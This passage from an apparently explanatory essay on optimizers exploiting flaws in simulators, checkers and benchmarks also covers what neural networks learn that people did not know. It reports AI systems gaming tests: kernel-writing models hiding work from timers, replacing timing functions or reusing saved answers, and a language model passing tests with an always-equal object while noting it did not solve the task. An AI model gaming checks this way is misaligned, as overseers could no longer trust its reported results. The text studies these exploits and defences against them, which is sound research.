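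Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved like this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* adds that the original developers of Q*bert had not known about the bug either, although they had worked on a different version. The bug is therefore one of the better candidates for a fact unknown to humans that an optimizer found, although it concerns one old program and some player may have found it decades ago without telling anyone. The points kept coming because the game did not advance to the next level as everyone expected, not because the scoring was faulty. The researchers listed the bug among their paper's contributions.

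They found a second trick, which the two accounts explain differently. The player jumps off the edge beside an enemy to lure it into jumping too, and repeats this indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the player loses a life each time but earns enough points for the kill to gain a new one. In that case the game works as written, and its score is the wrong objective for anyone who wanted the player to complete levels. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* says the game fails to count the lost life, and that this was a known bug.

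### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for touching objects. Each episode lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers had to stay still for the first 40%.

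After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the forts and climb in. After only 10 million more, the hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage.

After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps. They climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and "surfed" it across the floor to the fort. A person standing on a crate can't move it by pushing on it from above, but the simulator's movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was on the ground. An agent that held on to the box beneath it could therefore move both itself and the box.

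The score was reasonable, since seekers are supposed to find hiders. The designers had written the movement rule themselves but overlooked one of its consequences, so the fault was not hidden from them as the Q*bert bug was. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote in its announcement that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. An engineer checking the movement rule for problems could probably have identified this one.

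The exploit's late appearance is more worrying than the fault itself. Anyone who had stopped training at roughly 110 million episodes, when the hiders were locking away the ramps, would have seen no surfing and might have concluded that the environment was sound. Surfing appeared after more than three times as much training, and it depended on a situation that the earlier stages had created, with ramps locked at the edge and hiders shut in forts.

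The designers left surfing in the game. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their fort, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues mention other exploits, including hiders who fled the play area behind boxes they carried as shields. The published version penalises any agent that strays too far outside the area.

### Weak checkers in mathematics

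An automated checker can be exploited even when it involves no physics. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite programs, runs them, and scores their output with a checker the user supplies. It then rewrites the best programs further. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 67 mathematical problems. It made small improvements on the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best known solutions to 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

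The mathematicians also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in how they had set up a problem. Some loopholes arose because the set-up included cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable. Others arose because a checker tested a condition only at separate points when the problem required it to hold everywhere.

To illustrate the second kind, suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at every tested point, but it equals −1 halfway between them. A search that gains from negative values will tend to put them between the tested points. Checkers that treat two numbers as equal when they differ by a tiny amount have a similar weakness.

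These are misspecified scores. The designers' model of the mathematics was correct, and mathematicians know that a function's values at 101 points don't determine what it does in between, but the checker tested less than the designers wanted. Program repair had produced cruder versions of the same problem years earlier. An evolutionary system called GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

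Mathematics has an unusually good remedy, because a proof can cover all the cases that a checker skips. AlphaEvolve found new constructions of Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid-like space that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, a second AI system proved a formula for the size of one such set, and a third translated the proof into a form that a computer could verify step by step. In four dimensions, this translation was too difficult, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. People still have to state the right problem. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later project with AlphaEvolve, the mathematician's job is to design checkers whose scores reflect the intended mathematics.

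The Kakeya constructions were also new to people, and they were valid. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's successes as combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to find. So the same search can find both facts unknown to humans and faults in its checker, and a high score doesn't show which it has found.

### Benchmarks for fast code

The best recent figures on frequency come from a narrow area of programming, writing kernels for graphics processors. A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels save a lot of money, so several groups have trained language models to write them. A checker compares each kernel's output with that of a trusted reference program and times the kernel.

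*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a training run of this kind on KernelBench, a popular benchmark. Graphics processors can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench started and stopped its timer on the main stream. Of 250 generated programs, 82 (32.8%) put their calculations on an extra stream, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. The full set of programs appeared to run 18 times faster. Another trick was to postpone the calculation until the checker inspected the answer, after the timer had stopped.

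*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions. The four most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Share of submissions | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers, then converting the answer back | 6.4% | The score, which accepted a less accurate answer |
| Replacing the timing functions with ones that report shorter times | 3.3% | The environment, which let submitted code alter the timer |
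| Moving work to a stream outside the timed one | 2.5% | The environment, which let work escape the timer |
| Saving the answer during the accuracy check and reusing it during timing | 1.6% | The environment, which let one test supply the answer to another |

Unlike the anecdotes, these figures have denominators, but they include only detected exploits. The two percentages are not comparable, because one comes from a training run that rewarded the exploit and the other from agents' submissions to a benchmark with different checks.

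None of these tricks required a discovery, because streams, saved results and replaceable functions are ordinary features of the programmers' tools. Any experienced graphics programmer would recognise each exploit on sight. Some cases were even cruder, as in *Kevin* (2025), where a model copied the reference program and collected the reward for a correct answer without running any faster. The score was plainly misspecified. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) discusses kernels that achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times on KernelBench, for example by hard-coding the outputs for particular inputs. The study that reported those figures followed problems with an earlier system from the company Sakana AI.

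Designers first responded by banning the tricks they had caught. *Kevin* gave zero reward to any kernel whose code contained certain words, including "try" and "except", which the model had used to fall back on the reference program when its own code failed. Such a ban is easy to add, but it also rules out honest uses of those words and doesn't stop new tricks. *CANN Bench* (2026) instead makes defences part of the benchmark's specification. It rejects a run if the submitted code has interfered with the timer, and it requires a finished answer before accepting any result. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside the complete software framework that would normally use it. The timer and the accuracy check run in separate processes that the kernel can't reach, and the timed interval includes work on any stream. This prevents some exploits that nobody has listed, because the kernel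 has less to tamper with.

### Why most simulator exploits fail in the real world

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the gap between simulation and reality, for any given way of controlling a robot, as its simulated score minus its real one. Rearranging this gives

simulated score = real score + gap

An optimizer that works only in the simulator receives only the total, so it can do equally well by raising either term. Sims's fastest twitchers got much of their speed from the gap. If someone had built them and put them in a pool, they would have lost that part of their speed, because real water doesn't have the error from Euler integration. Box surfing and Feldt's gentle landings would fail for the same reason.

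*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a controller that relied on a simulator's inaccuracies can endanger a real robot and anyone near it. Feldt's software is an obvious example, since it would have subjected a real aircraft to the enormous force that the simulator recorded as zero.

A more accurate simulator shrinks the gap between simulation and reality but can't remove it. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, reports a consensus that accuracy alone will not be enough. It surveys methods that train a robot in many slightly different simulators, varying quantities such as friction and mass or disturbing what the robot senses and does. An exploit that needs one exact value of friction will then fail in most of the simulators and score worse than a strategy that works in all of them.

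Varying a simulator doesn't help with a fault that every version shares. Baker and colleagues varied the walls, boxes and starting positions in hide-and-seek but kept the same movement rule, and box surfing still appeared. The variation seems to have helped it emerge, because when they removed the walls and fixed the positions, the agents never got beyond the first two stages.

Improving a simulator's physics also does not fix a bad test of success. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot inserting a part into a fixture. The simulator counts the insertion as a success if the part reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. The remedy is to compare the simulator's successes with physical outcomes and rewrite the test.

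Software exploits differ from exploits of simulated physics because they don't have to transfer to a world with different physics. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move an enormous distance away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Those crashes happened on real computers, as did the exploits of a kernel that replaces a timing function and of the AI agents that have since broken out of their test environments. An agent that acts through computer commands is often tested in an environment built from the same operating systems and networks as the world outside, so a flaw it finds in one may well exist in the other.

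## Why does search find effects that designers left out?

An optimizer keeps whatever scores well, whether or not the designers had it in mind. Thompson wrote that the evolutionary process behind his chip had no information about how the transistors were meant to behave, so it used whatever they happened to do. This explains why a search can end up relying on an unmodelled channel, but not which channels it will use, how much searching it takes to find them, or what changes when an agent plans instead of using trial and error.

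### Three conditions for using a channel

An optimizer will come to rely on a channel only if all of the following hold:

- **Some available action affects it.** The cleaning robot can change the air around its sensor by parking somewhere else, but it can't change the weather. Bird and Layzell argue that simulated evolution could not in practice have produced their radio, because the experimenters would first have had to think of radio waves and write them into the program.
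- **The score responds to it.** The robot's shadow, for example, does nothing to the dust reading. The response also has to stand out from random variation in the score, or the optimizer will keep the wrong candidates.
- **The search can reach it.** The optimizer must at some point try a candidate that uses the channel, and for most channels this depends on what it tried and kept before.

These conditions don't depend on what people know, but designers block the channels they think of, as Layzell did with mains hum. The channels that stay open are therefore mostly ones that the designers overlooked, couldn't have known about, or thought harmless.

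### How selection favours the hidden part of a score

Suppose a candidate's score is *S* = *M* + *H*, where *M* is the part that the designers' model accounts for and *H* is the part it leaves out. Assume that *M* and *H* are independent across randomly chosen candidates, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. How much of a high score should we expect to come from *H*?

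For normal variables, the expected value of *H* given *S* lies on a straight line through zero, with slope cov(*H*, *S*) / var(*S*). Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Because *M* and *H* are independent, cov(*H*, *S*) is just var(*H*), and var(*S*) is var(*M*) + var(*H*). So

expected *H* given *S* = *S* × var(*H*) / (var(*M*) + var(*H*))

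*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models optimized against an imperfect score. It gives the corresponding formula for the part of the score that reflects what designers want, which makes up the remainder.

If *M* has a standard deviation of 3 and *H* of 1, the hidden share is one tenth. The best of 100 random candidates will score about 7.9 on average, with about 0.8 of that coming from *H*, and the best of 100,000 will score about 13.9, with about 1.4 from *H*. The average candidate gets nothing from *H*, so picking the top scorer is enough to produce a hidden contribution without anyone looking for one. This is a mild problem, because the modelled part also rises, from about 7.1 to 12.5, and the designers get nine tenths of the apparent value.

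### A rare channel with a large bonus

A bell curve suits a hidden part made up of many small influences. Many of the exploits in simulators and games were different, because most candidates gained nothing from the channel and a few gained a lot. Suppose that *H* is 20 for one candidate in 10,000 and zero for all the others, with *M* as before. A search of *n* random candidates includes at least one that uses the channel with probability

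1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 1% for 100 candidates and 99.995% for 100,000. The larger search will include about ten channel users on average. The best of its ordinary candidates will score about 13, so one of the channel users will almost certainly win.

| Typical result | Best of 100 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning score | 7.5 | 24.5 |
| Part the designers modelled | 7.5 | 4.5 |
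| Part they left out | 0 | 20 |

Searching a thousand times harder more than triples the score and makes the modelled part 40% worse. The winner only has to be the best of about ten channel users, which is weaker competition than the best of 100 ordinary candidates. (A selector that picked at random from the top tenth would rarely choose a channel user, which is the idea behind quantilizers.)

The designers would have had little warning that the channel would supply about 80% of the winning score. The variance of *H* is only 0.04, compared with 9 for *M*, so the formula for normal variables would attribute less than half a percent of any score to the channel. Across all candidates, the correlation between the score and the modelled part is about 0.998, so the score looks like an almost perfect measure of that part until someone selects hard on it. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point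 that weak optimization may never show a measure breaking down, because only strong optimization reaches the region where the measure behaves differently.

The harm in this example is temporary, because the bonus is fixed. A search of ten million candidates would include about 1,000 channel users, and the best of them would have a modelled part of about 9.7. For the harm to persist, larger searches would have to keep finding rarer channels with larger bonuses.

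### Heavy tails and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Several mathematicians have worked out when this is true, and it depends mostly on how common very large errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so there is always some chance of a value far larger than any seen so far.

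*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when candidates are selected for scoring above a threshold. Each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected candidates back to that of unselected ones, because a huge score almost always comes from a huge error alone. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit, as happens when both follow bell curves.

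El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) derive a rule of thumb for errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak effect.

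Which case applies is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are neural networks trained to score text as people would, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Random samples reveal little about the extremes, so the researchers also searched for text that would score unusually well, and found only small gains. These results are somewhat reassuring about the two reward models, but they don't carry over to sensors or game software. A few thousand random games of Q*bert would have shown no sign of the bug that could add hundreds of thousands of points.

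These results also assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often false. A robot that spends its time beside the radiator isn't cleaning. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. For normal variables with covariance *c*, their result implies that the hidden share of a high score becomes

(var(*H*) + *c*) / (var(*M*) + var(*H*) + 2*c*)

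and the modelled share is (var(*M*) + *c*) over the same total. If *H* varies more than *M* and *c* is negative enough, the modelled share is negative, so higher scores go with worse work even though neither part has a heavy tail. With var(*M*) = 1, var(*H*) = 4 and *c* = −1.5, for example, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of *M*. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and there the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises.

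However, an error isn't necessarily harmful. If a sensor always reads five units too high, the optimizer will pick the same candidate as it would with a perfect sensor. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant offset like this to argue that an error matters only through its relation to the behaviour that optimization favours.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments with language models in which the true score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. The formula for independent normal variables rules out that fall. The paper attributes the fall mostly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

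Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied a simple kind of search in which a language model writes *n* answers to a problem and a reward model picks one. They used a set of 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The average matters most in a small search and the extremes matter most in a large one, so accuracy can rise and then fall. If both groups follow bell curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

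*n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the safe amount of search is about 3,000 answers. If the means differ by only 1, it is about seven. The safe amount can therefore depend sharply on quantities that designers know only approximately.

This mathematics applies in the same way to an unmodelled channel and a misspecified score, since *H* can stand for either. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a result about misspecified scores by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimizing a score that omits some of the features people care about can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions.

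### Why blind search needs partial credit

The calculations above assume that every candidate is drawn at random, but most optimizers modify candidates that scored well earlier. The candidates they can reach therefore depend on which intermediate steps the score rewards.

Suppose a channel opens only when 20 switches are all in the right position. Random guessing finds that combination about once in a million tries. If each correct switch raises the score slightly, an optimizer can flip one switch at a time, keep the flips that help, and finish within 20 tests. If the score doesn't change until all 20 are right, flipping one at a time gives the optimizer no guidance, and it has to guess.

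Thompson's early experiments failed because his score recorded only whether a circuit's output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1. He succeeded when he measured the average voltage, because even a very slight difference between the tones then counted as progress. The successful run made about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, a tiny number compared with the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible circuits. It found a working circuit only because each small improvement made the next one easier to reach.

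Search can reach an effect through intermediate steps that are rewarded for other reasons. Layzell rewarded strong output to encourage oscillators, and this also favoured the amplifiers that became radios. Bird and Layzell give an example from biology. A bone that was part of the gill apparatus in fish later propped up the jaw, and in land animals it came to carry vibrations in the ear. The bone was useful at each stage, so natural selection could favour it before it had any role in hearing.

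Partial credit can also stall a search. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, a type of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded outputs more likely. If a bad output earns more than the model's current average, training can stall near it even though the best output would earn more, much as Thompson's search stalled on circuits that copied their input. An unmodelled channel too weak to produce the highest score can therefore still draw the search away from the intended solution.

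### Planning through a channel that has never paid

An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions doesn't need small rewards along the way. Suppose the robot has observed that the air near a radiator is dry and that its sensor reads high in a steamy bathroom. It can then infer that parking by the radiator will lower its final reading, even though it has never finished a routine there or been rewarded for going near one. It can even plan a route of 20 steps that are each useless on their own, if its predictions are accurate enough.

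The agent here is using a world model, a means of predicting what state will follow from a given state and action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some agents must have one, however their designers built them. The theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals made up of several steps, with a failure rate that isn't too far from the best possible. To recover the model, the proof offers the agent choices between two goals. Whichever goal it pursues shows which one is easier to achieve, and enough of these choices pin down the probabilities of the transitions. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals and *δ* is the failure rate relative to an ideal agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

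√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If an agent handles 51-step goals perfectly, its estimate of the probability of an event is off by at most 0.1 when the true probability is one half. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 0.002, twenty times the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a capable agent has learned about rare events, so a channel that depends on one may be missing from the agent's model as well as from the designers'.

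Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can act perfectly without a world model. Their theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which no real robot can do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) is about extending the theorem to agents that can't.

Planning can find channels without feedback along the way, but only if the agent's predictions are accurate. A planner that trusted Thompson and Layzell's simulation of the tone discriminator would have rejected the design without building it. Trial and error can find channels that nobody can predict, as long as the score gives frequent feedback. An agent that experiments, updates its model and then plans can find both kinds of channel.

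### Exploiting a regularity without representing it

Layzell's radios depended on signals from PCs, but nothing in the circuits or the evolutionary program represented a PC or a radio wave. The search kept one arrangement of switches because it had scored well. A planning robot that has learned about dry air, by contrast, tracks humidity internally and uses that to choose among actions. The two can look the same from outside because each ends up relying on something nearby, the robot on a radiator and the circuits on PCs. The difference matters in three practical ways.

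A robot that represents why a behavior works can adapt when the setting changes. If it has only learned to park in one corner, it will keep doing so in summer, when the radiator is off, and gain nothing. A robot that represents the link between warmth, humidity and the reading can look for a sunny window instead. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because the agent has to know which things cause which. Blind search can produce solutions that work more widely, but only if the trials vary, as they do in randomized simulators. Thompson proposed the same remedy for hardware, with every circuit tested on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

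An agent that represents a channel can also choose when to use it. It can use the channel when that helps, leave it alone when someone is watching, or combine it with other plans. A habit formed by trial and error may appear in just some circumstances too, but only because training happened to favour that pattern.

The last question is whether the system has any knowledge that people could extract. Neither Thompson's circuit nor the program that evolved it contained an account of how the circuit worked, so people had to investigate it from outside. An agent with an internal model of the channel may have such knowledge. Richens and colleagues offer their method as a step towards extracting it, but they say the theorem shows only that a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, or settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

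Behaviour can shift gradually from one of these categories to another during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. The reward was the fraction of tests passed. In one example, the task was to sort a list. At step 20 of training, the model wrote an honest solution. At step 40, it submitted an object that compares as equal to anything, so that any test comparing it with the right answer would pass, and in its written reasoning it treated this as a legitimate solution. By step 80 it expressed doubt, and by step 140 it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

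The exploit was the same at steps 40 and 140, but by the later step the model also represented the difference between passing the tests and doing the task. Its answers to questions during the run showed that it got better at judging whether solutions were correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before it exploited the tests regularly. Other language models graded these answers and people checked a sample, so the exact order is somewhat uncertain. But removing the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activity reduced the exploitation, which suggests that the model was using this information and not just producing explanations afterwards.

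### Does more search help the designers too?

A larger search is more likely to find a channel, but it also gives designers more evidence that the channel exists. Such evidence revealed the flaw in Thompson's measuring equipment and the overflow in Feldt's aircraft simulator. In the rare-channel example, a plot of the 100,000 scores would show about ten candidates far above the rest. Designers can notice an exploit and discard the candidate without understanding the exploit, even if it relies on a fact that no human knew.

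Yano and colleagues use this idea to decide automatically when to stop a search. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores as they come in and treats the higher group as correct answers. It stops the search once the lower group's scores vary more than the higher group's and the predicted crossing point has passed. It needs no answer key. On problems where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, it gave better answers with less computation. However, it would do badly in the rare-channel example, because the highest-scoring group there uses the channel.

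This weakness is hard to avoid if designers look only at the score. Layzell needed an oscilloscope to find out that some of his best circuits weren't oscillating. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit to check whether the top-scoring candidates are the most useful, but someone has to supply the true outcomes. Doing so takes little effort for arithmetic problems and much more for a robot's effect on a flat, and it may be impossible if people can't tell a good result from a bad one.

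The designers' tests also have to be large enough to catch rare channels. A test with 10,000 candidates has a 37% chance of missing a channel that one candidate in 10,000 uses, and it takes about 30,000 candidates to be 95% sure of seeing it. If the system tries 100,000 candidates after testing, it will almost certainly find what the designers missed. Some channels don't exist during testing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that tests on fixed data can't reveal effects that appear only once an algorithm changes its surroundings, as a recommendation system does when it alters what its users like.

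Closing a known channel may not end the exploitation either. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the loopholes in their tests, the models exploited the remaining ones. When the researchers switched to a reward that reflected the real task, the models cheated less, but they could still reason about exploits when asked, and they soon cheated again when the flawed reward was restored. Repeated patching will work if there are few channels and each repair is permanent. Beigi and colleagues could have closed all three loopholes because they had chosen them, but designers of a physical system have no list of the channels it contains.

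## What have trained models learned that people did not know?

An optimizer can exploit an effect that nothing in the system represents, as Layzell's search did when it produced radios. A trained neural network, by contrast, often holds information in its internal activity that researchers can test for, and in several cases this information has surprised specialists. Some of it is a correlation nobody had noticed, such as a difference between men's and women's eyes. Some is closer to a concept, which experts can learn from examples. Networks also help produce designs that work although nobody can explain them. For safety, it matters whether the information gave a model a new way to act or only improved its predictions.

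### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors use these photographs to look for disease, but knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from one.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, then tested the networks on 12,026 other people from a British research cohort and 999 from an American eye-screening service. In both groups, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen man had a 97% chance of getting a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give 50%. The networks' age estimates for the British group were off by 3.3 years on average,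 compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

To look for the cues, the researchers trained separate networks that map which parts of an image most influence a prediction. Ophthalmologists who did not know what each network was predicting then described the maps for 100 photographs. The maps for age and blood pressure mostly highlighted blood vessels, and those for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. This suggests where the difference is but doesn't identify it. The mapping networks were also smaller and less powerful than the ones used for the accuracy figures, so the two sets may have relied on different cues.

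In 2020 Yamashita and colleagues found some of the difference between male and female retinas using ordinary measurements. They measured features such as the angles of the main blood vessels and the colour around the optic disc in 112 healthy volunteers. Together these features identified sex with an AUC of about 0.78, well short of the networks' accuracy.

This is a good example of a fact people did not know, but the networks could use it only to make predictions. The medical gain was modest. A network trained to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator and 0.66 for age alone.

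### Race from an X-ray

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found in *Reading Race* that ordinary neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists normally can't do. They used three American collections with more than 240,000 patients, and relied on self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a biological one. The main networks identified Black patients with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. The AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, so a quirk of one hospital's equipment can't be the whole explanation.

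They then tried to find the cue by testing other sources of information and by removing parts of the images:

- Body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, and lists of the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61.
- Dimming the brightest parts of the image, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 or above.
- Blanking out any one ninth of the image made almost no difference. Most single ninths were enough for a fairly accurate prediction by themselves.
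- Filtering out the large shapes and keeping only fine texture left the networks accurate even when the radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

Banerjee and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible. A later study by William Lotter (2024) found that technical settings used in taking and processing chest X-rays influence these predictions, partly because of biases in the clinical datasets. Part of the cue may therefore come from how hospitals take and process X-rays rather than from patients' bodies.

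Networks can also pick up information about a patient's race without being trained to predict it. The researchers froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. This layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The researchers think such models probably use racial cues in their decisions, but the experiment shows only that the information was available inside the network. Testing whether its diagnoses depended on race would require changing that information and checking whether the diagnoses changed.

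A network could cause harm just by classifying images. Suppose a hospital deletes race from its records before training, but doctors have underdiagnosed some disease in Black patients. The X-rays still contain information about race, so a network could use it to match the recorded diagnoses better. A radiologist comparing the network's answers with the X-rays would have no way of noticing this.

### Patterns too faint to see

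People can recognise a dog in a photograph by its ears or its shape. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image classifiers also use "non-robust features", patterns that are highly predictive but too fragile and faint to mean anything to people. They proposed this to explain adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. On this view, the changes add real evidence, invisible to people, for the wrong category.

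In their most striking experiment, the researchers took a photograph of, say, a dog, changed its pixels slightly until a trained classifier identified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They built a whole collection of pictures this way, which to a person looked mislabelled. They chose the new labels at random, so the visible contents of a picture gave no clue to its label. A new network trained only on this collection still classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with ten categories to choose from. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the pixel changes had added, and those patterns were evidently present in normal photographs too.

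Later work has disputed how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are entangled with things people recognise, such as small parts of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out adversarial examples that don't use predictive features, which it calls adversarial bugs and attributes to blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that non-robust features are much less useful for other kinds of training, such as learning from unlabelled images. Non-robust features are therefore real regularities in the data, but they may not be general knowledge about dogs and cats.

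A classifier only labels images, so it can't use a non-robust feature to pursue a goal. But people can exploit the feature by altering an image to get the label they want.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Unlike these networks, AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, chooses actions. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players lack and teach them to grandmasters.

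They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which should favour ideas learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. Its network represents each position along a line by a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v*, with as many zeros as possible, such that

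*v* · *z* (preferred line) > *v* · *z* (inferior line)

at each step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Each *v* is a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's preferred plans consistently increase or consistently avoid.

Most of the candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a weaker player could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. It kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns in human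 games could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. This tests novelty only indirectly, because strong players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
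|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles. The fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. Together, the four went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24. The two sets of puzzles were different, and no comparison group solved both without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could come from practice or from an easier second set. The result is encouraging evidence that people can learn these ideas, but it isn't precise enough to show how well.

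In one of the positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated to the same square. Provoking a pawn advance is a familiar idea, but this advance left the opponent's king vulnerable, which made it possible in one line to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and gradually gain the upper hand. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move clever. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero mostly combines known ideas in ways that break the rules of thumb people learn.

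Teaching did not always work. Before the lesson, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where the idea was to gain space by giving up a pawn, but he missed a similar move after it. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but decided against it, perhaps because they trusted their usual strategies more.

AlphaZero won games with these concepts, so they did give it new ways to act, though only within the game. Experts would not have thought of these options but could mostly appreciate them once they saw them.

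### Working designs without an explanation

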